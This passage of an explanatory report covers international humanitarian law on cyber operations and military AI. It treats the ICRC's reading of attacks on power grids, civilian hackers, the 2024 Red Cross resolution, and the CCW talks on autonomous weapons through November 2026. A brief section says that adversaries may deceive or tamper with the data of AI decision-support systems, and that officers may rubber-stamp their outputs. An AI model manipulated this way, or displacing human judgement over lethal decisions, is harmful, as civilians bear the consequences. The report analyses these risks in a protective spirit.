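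The ICRC would call this an attack simply because it disables part of the grid. Denmark would not consider the effect on the breakers enough, but it also counts foreseeable indirect effects, so the likely death of patients would make it an attack. The two readings give different answers if the hospital has good generators and nobody expects deaths or damage. The ICRC would still require a full proportionality judgement about a week without power in the town. A state that followed the narrow reading might accept only the vaguer duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

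Next, the army has to show that the substation is a military objective. Supplying the bunker may make it one, but the military advantage of attacking it could be small if the bunker has its own generators. The rest of the grid remains civilian.

The planners must also take precautions. They should find out what the hospital depends on, because, as Gisel and Olejnik reported, the spare capacity that protects a grid as a whole may not help a hospital that relies on one node. If the hackers can switch off the line to the bunker without cutting power elsewhere, they must do that. Gisel and Olejnik also argue that if a cyber operation is feasible and would harm civilians less than a bomb, the duty of precaution requires the army to use it.

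Any remaining harm, including indirect harm, counts in the proportionality judgement. Rodenhäuser and Mačák (2025), two of Gisel's colleagues, note that a power cut in a cold climate can make pipes freeze and burst, which cuts off the water too. If the malware could spread uncontrollably to other countries' grids, the army is not allowed to use it at all.

### Civilian hackers and technology companies

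Gisel's recent work also covers the people who carry out cyber operations. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a post that Gisel co-signed, summarised a joint study by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute. Analysts had counted dozens of civilian hacker groups in recent conflicts, many of which targeted banks, hospitals and online pharmacies.

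Such hackers must obey IHL. Those who disrupt an enemy's military operations may also count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and so become lawful targets. But in the authors' view, civilians do not lose protection merely by using a smartphone near the fighting, even apparently to film soldiers. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a civilian is protected.

They asked states to keep civilians away from such work where feasible, and otherwise to bring them into the armed forces or at least warn them. States must also try to prevent violations by hackers within their jurisdiction, and can't escape responsibility by disguising their own agents as volunteers. Companies that serve armies should separate military systems from civilian ones where they can, because a data centre that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a target. This is sound advice, but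 separation costs money, and armies often buy commercial cloud services because those services are large and shared.

### What the 2024 resolution achieved

In October 2024 states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in war, at their 34th International Conference in Geneva. The ICRC had proposed it, and it passed without a vote. Four months later, Gisel and Rodenhäuser assessed it in *A steppingstone for more?*

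Its main achievement was agreement that IHL serves to protect civilians "against the risks arising from ICT [information and communication technology] activities". This was progress after two decades of argument over whether IHL applied at all, although the resolution does not bind states as a treaty would. It called on warring parties to protect medical services, humanitarian work, and infrastructure that serves several countries, such as undersea cables. It also encouraged the ICRC to keep studying a "digital emblem", an electronic version of the red cross to mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent reports that nearly 160 technology companies soon promised to support that project.

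The resolution acknowledged a "diversity of views" on how the rules apply and did not settle the question. Gisel and Rodenhäuser wrote that staying at the lowest common denominator was not enough. They wanted states to work on non-physical damage, data and civilian hackers, and hoped for progress in consultations that six states and the ICRC had launched in September 2024.

Those consultations have been slow to close the gaps. ICRC legal adviser Zhou (2026) reported in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that the organisers had published a first draft of their conclusions on 1 April 2026 and aimed to finish by the end of the year. Zhou still listed the status of data and of operations that only disable a system among the open questions.

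### The human-centred approach to AI

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* is dated 6 June 2019. An edited version appeared in the International Review of the Red Cross in 2021 under the ICRC's copyright. Neither version credits Gisel.

The ICRC is concerned with three uses of AI in war. AI may give weapons and other unmanned machines more autonomy, create new forms of cyber and information warfare, and change how armed forces make decisions in general. Its "human-centred approach" means keeping human control and judgement in tasks and decisions that can have serious consequences for people's lives. Under this approach, AI may help the person who decides but should not replace them.

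The last of these uses includes decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends military decisions. The tank-recognition software that shows its result to a soldier is one example. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the decision. Conversely, the ICRC points out that air defences can be autonomous weapons but generally contain no AI.

Keeping a person in the process does not remove the danger. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2020), a contribution to the law blog Opinio Juris' symposium on the ICRC's approach, says that the same analysis could help a commander spare civilians or lead to an unlawful strike. Suppose software labels a truck as a troop carrier and an officer approves the strike within seconds because the software has usually been right. The officer has formally made the decision but exercised very little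 judgement. Zhou and Greipl, in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, describe this possible "erosion of human judgement" as the new problem. The officer's approval is meaningful only if the officer has the time and information to check the label and a real possibility of rejecting it.

The ICRC adds that an enemy may deliberately deceive such systems or tamper with their data, and that AI could speed up war and enlarge its scale. Zhou expects AI to make cyber operations faster and larger too, and in some cases more autonomous. The ICRC has not asked states to ban decision-support systems. In practice its approach depends on how armies train their officers and how much time they give them, and outsiders can hardly verify either.

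### Why ask for a treaty on weapons but not on cyber operations?

The ICRC asks states to affirm existing law on cyber operations and agree on how to interpret it, but it has wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. This is partly because existing law covers most of the cyber harm that concerns the ICRC, if "attack" and "object" mean what the ICRC says they mean, while no interpretation of existing law would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons outright. There is also an ethical objection to letting a machine's calculation decide whether someone is killed, and a cyber operation that cuts off power doesn't raise a closely comparable one.

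The two policies are more alike in how they treat unpredictability. Malware that spreads by itself and acts only on one type of industrial controller works rather like an autonomous weapon with a target profile. In both fields, the ICRC holds that IHL already forbids tools whose effects the user cannot limit. It wants a treaty to make this explicit only for autonomous weapons.

Disagreement among states over existing rules can't fully explain the different approach, since states disagree at least as much about cyber operations. The reason is more likely tactical. Some governments still doubted that IHL applied to cyber operations at all, and asking for a new treaty could have suggested that the existing ones did not cover them. China and Russia, which had warned against legitimising cyber war, had also proposed a code of conduct in 2011 that included pledges not to spread "information weapons".

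Gisel and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that the law might need strengthening if states interpreted it narrowly, and that any new rules on cyber operations should build on IHL. If most states came to share Denmark's reading of "attack", his argument would support a treaty on cyber operations too.

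## How have states answered the call for new rules?

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the CCW's parties did not open those negotiations at their November conference. After a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Russia and the United States resisted a stronger mandate, and either could have blocked one alone under the consensus rule.

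### How the ICRC takes part

The ICRC is not a state, so it can't join the CCW or block a decision there. It can speak and submit papers, including draft treaty language, but its wording gets into a text only if governments accept it.

The ICRC's statements on record to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which CCW states formally discuss these weapons, were made in the institution's name. They include its statements in March 2023 (ICRC, 2023) and a year later (ICRC, 2024). *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024), a list of speakers by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives the title of the ICRC's speaker on autonomous weapons that November as "Ms.", so the speaker was not Gisel.

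Gisel has delivered the ICRC's statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, every October since 2023, from *The international community must restore the vision of disarmament* (2023) to *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026). In one sentence of the 2025 speech, *UN General Assembly 80th session*, he urged states to build on the GGE's work and "move quickly to negotiate a legally binding instrument". The speech also covered nuclear weapons, arms transfers and the bombing of cities.

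### From the first talks to the 2026 deadline

CCW states agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings began in 2014, and the GGE later took over. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding and do not ban anything. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* blamed the two governments for a weak outcome in one of the early rounds, saying they had objected to references to human control.

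The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's own Council of Delegates (2022) said the ICRC's 2021 position had won "significant support among many states and international experts". In December 2021, Maurer (2021) asked the CCW's Sixth Review Conference for legally binding limits. These conferences, held about every five years, can set new work for the parties. This one told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said the result fell "shockingly short".

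In May 2023 the GGE agreed on conclusions that the ICRC described as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits. The ICRC thought the structure could form the basis for new law but wanted "more specific and practical regulations".

Five months later Spoljaric and Guterres made their first joint appeal, the UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*. They asked states to open negotiations on a binding instrument and finish them by 2026. They accepted that general legal rules already cover autonomous weapons, but warned that without a specific agreement states can "hold different views about how these general rules apply".

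In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let the group draft without committing states to a treaty. The appeal still had some influence, and several delegates cited it when the GGE's chair briefed them in New York in October 2025, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By then, however, states could not realistically conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and supporters hoped at most to start negotiating one.

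### The ICRC's two missing rules

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked with a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the CCW's term) as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the ICRC's definition. Any agreement on parts of the text was provisional until there was consensus on the whole.

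In den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. The ICRC called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, which it wanted in 2027, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asked states to preserve the definition, the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and the requirements for testing in realistic conditions. It also wanted to keep a prohibition on using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and requirements that they be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft therefore already contained much of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

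The draft did not contain the other ban, on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The chair had also dropped a rule from earlier versions that restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed adding the ban and restoring the rule. Its anti-personnel clause would outlaw weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people.

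The working paper gives reasons for this ban that go beyond the battlefield. Police might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them. The ICRC supported the rule on objects by repeating that a civilian vehicle may no longer be in military use when the weapon strikes it.

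The ICRC thus endorsed, as a starting point, a text that lacked one of the two bans it wants. Larson reported that in the same month Spoljaric and Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". The two positions are compatible if negotiations follow, because states could then add a ban. But governments may treat a compromise text as the most they will ever accept.

### How the September report became weaker

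The GGE met on 31 August for its last session, and in den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On 3 September he presented a revised draft. He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations objected that "shall" implied treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

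Most of the first reactions were favourable, according to that day's United Nations transcript. South Korea and Canada could accept the text as it stood, and Japan and Australia broadly supported it. Switzerland called it "a possible landing zone" but also a minimum, and warned that further deletions could jeopardise the whole package. Austria regretted the loss of the deleted paragraph, which it said had covered manufacturing among other issues. France and Portugal reminded the other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty, which helps explain why so many governments could accept the text.

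Further cuts followed before the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The final version referred only to IHL instead of all international law, and it no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

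That last cut removed the requirement that weapons be predictable, which the ICRC had called essential. Without it, a rule against effects that the user cannot limit is hard to apply. The report kept a definition, a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch considered this enough for states to start negotiations.

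It also published a count of 76 states that have expressed support for moving to negotiations on binding rules, and used it as evidence of record support. By Stop Killer Robots' tally, 70 of them are CCW parties, or about 55% of the 128. The count is not a vote on any text, and a state can want negotiations without wanting the ICRC's ban on anti-personnel weapons. The CCW also decides by consensus, so a majority cannot open negotiations on its own.

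### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 12 November, four days before the Seventh Review Conference opened, the ICRC (2026) published a statement by Spoljaric whose title urged states not to let machines take over warfare. The ICRC wanted countries to draft binding rules within a year, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Guterres told delegates from more than 120 states by video that the rules should include "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

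On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had signalled its concerns in August, when it accepted the GGE's arrangements for non-governmental and regional organisations on condition that these organisations did not politicise the work or accuse states. It also said that this set no precedent for other CCW meetings. Citing Politico, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, in November, and that states continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

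The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. The wording changed as follows:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
2. By Thursday evening the main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
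3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols under it.
4. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same without the presumption.
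5. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Supporters of a treaty had therefore dropped their demand for binding rules before Russia forced the removal of the word "negotiate". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

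At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, negotiators announced a deal to extend talks on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will report back in 2028, and the rules it proposes could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

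The optimistic view has some merit, since the mandate has advanced, though only through small changes in wording. In 2021 the task was to "elaborate" only "possible measures". In 2023 it was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself.

The ICRC (2026) was less satisfied. In a response posted on 20 November and updated the next day, it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and renewed its call for one. The Associated Press quoted its long-standing demand that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". On 24 November Spoljaric raised the subject at the UN Security Council, in a speech whose title the ICRC (2026) used to call for keeping the conduct of hostilities within "the limits of human control".

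### The case against a treaty

Diplomats did the final bargaining behind closed doors, so outsiders have to infer much of the American and Russian case from the changes the two governments sought. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said, without giving a reason, that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

The main legal objection to new rules is that existing law is enough. Digital Watch lists this view among the options before the GGE in 2021. On this view, distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, so a commander who launches one without being able to limit its effects already breaks the law. A treaty would then either repeat existing duties or restrict weapons that armies can use lawfully. The pressure to confine the September report to IHL fits this view, as does a draft sentence from November under which an instrument would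 mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary".

The ICRC replies that states read the general rules differently, and that an instrument has to do more than restate them. The two sides largely agree on the law about unpredictable weapons, since the ICRC also thinks that existing rules largely forbid them. A government that agrees should give up little by saying so in a treaty. The disagreement over anti-personnel weapons is deeper. Existing law doesn't ban them outright, so a government that calls it sufficient accepts that some uses of these weapons may remain lawful. It could defend this position by arguing, for instance, that good sensors will spare civilians, but it would have to answer the ICRC's point about wounded and surrendering soldiers.

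Some delegations also objected to the draft's vocabulary. In den Bosch acknowledged in September that these delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. The complaint is fair for words like "predictable", for which the ICRC itself gives no numerical threshold, but it is a better reason to define the terms than to delete them.

The American preference for guidelines has some practical appeal, because guidelines can be revised as technology changes, and governments that would never ratify a treaty might follow them. But five years is a long time to discuss them, and the GGE had already produced non-binding conclusions in 2023. Georgia Hinds, one of the two ICRC advisers who contributed to Gisel's Bruges paper, told NPR that the ethical problem of letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

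The Associated Press reported that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers, also want a freer hand to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Governments fear giving up a weapon that their rivals may keep, and the ICRC's legal arguments do little to remove that fear. A treaty that included those rivals might reduce it, if states could verify compliance.

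Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol. South Korea and Japan had welcomed the draft in September, so they may object more to the legal form than to the content.

### Whether to leave the CCW

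Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to pursue rules "elsewhere". The argument for leaving the CCW is that its consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text then as well. Governments negotiated the 1997 mine-ban treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW, after talks inside it had produced too little. States could also start in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and 21 states sponsored a further draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

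The argument for keeping negotiations in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that the major military powers belong to it. Russia and the United States did not join the mine-ban treaty and would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons written without them. Such a treaty could still bind its members, discourage exports and make the weapons less respectable, but it would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use them in large numbers.

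Gisel also used his 2025 speech to the First Committee to defend treaties that ban weapons. He said the ICRC was "dismayed" that one state had left the cluster munitions convention and that six had announced plans to withdraw from the mine-ban treaty or suspend it. All six border Russia. When war seems close, states find it difficult to keep a ban that a dangerous neighbour never accepted, and a ban on autonomous weapons could face the same problem.

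Before the November conference, the ICRC favoured the CCW. Spoljaric and Guterres called the meeting "the clearest path available" to negotiations, and the ICRC insisted in its working paper that the GGE's work since 2024 "must not be lost". The conference's outcome weakens the first reason for favouring the CCW more than the second.

States could also draft a treaty elsewhere while the Geneva talks continue. The threat of an outside treaty would put little pressure on Russia, which could ignore it. It might have more effect on France, Germany or Japan, which would have to choose between joining a treaty they had not shaped and explaining why they stayed out.
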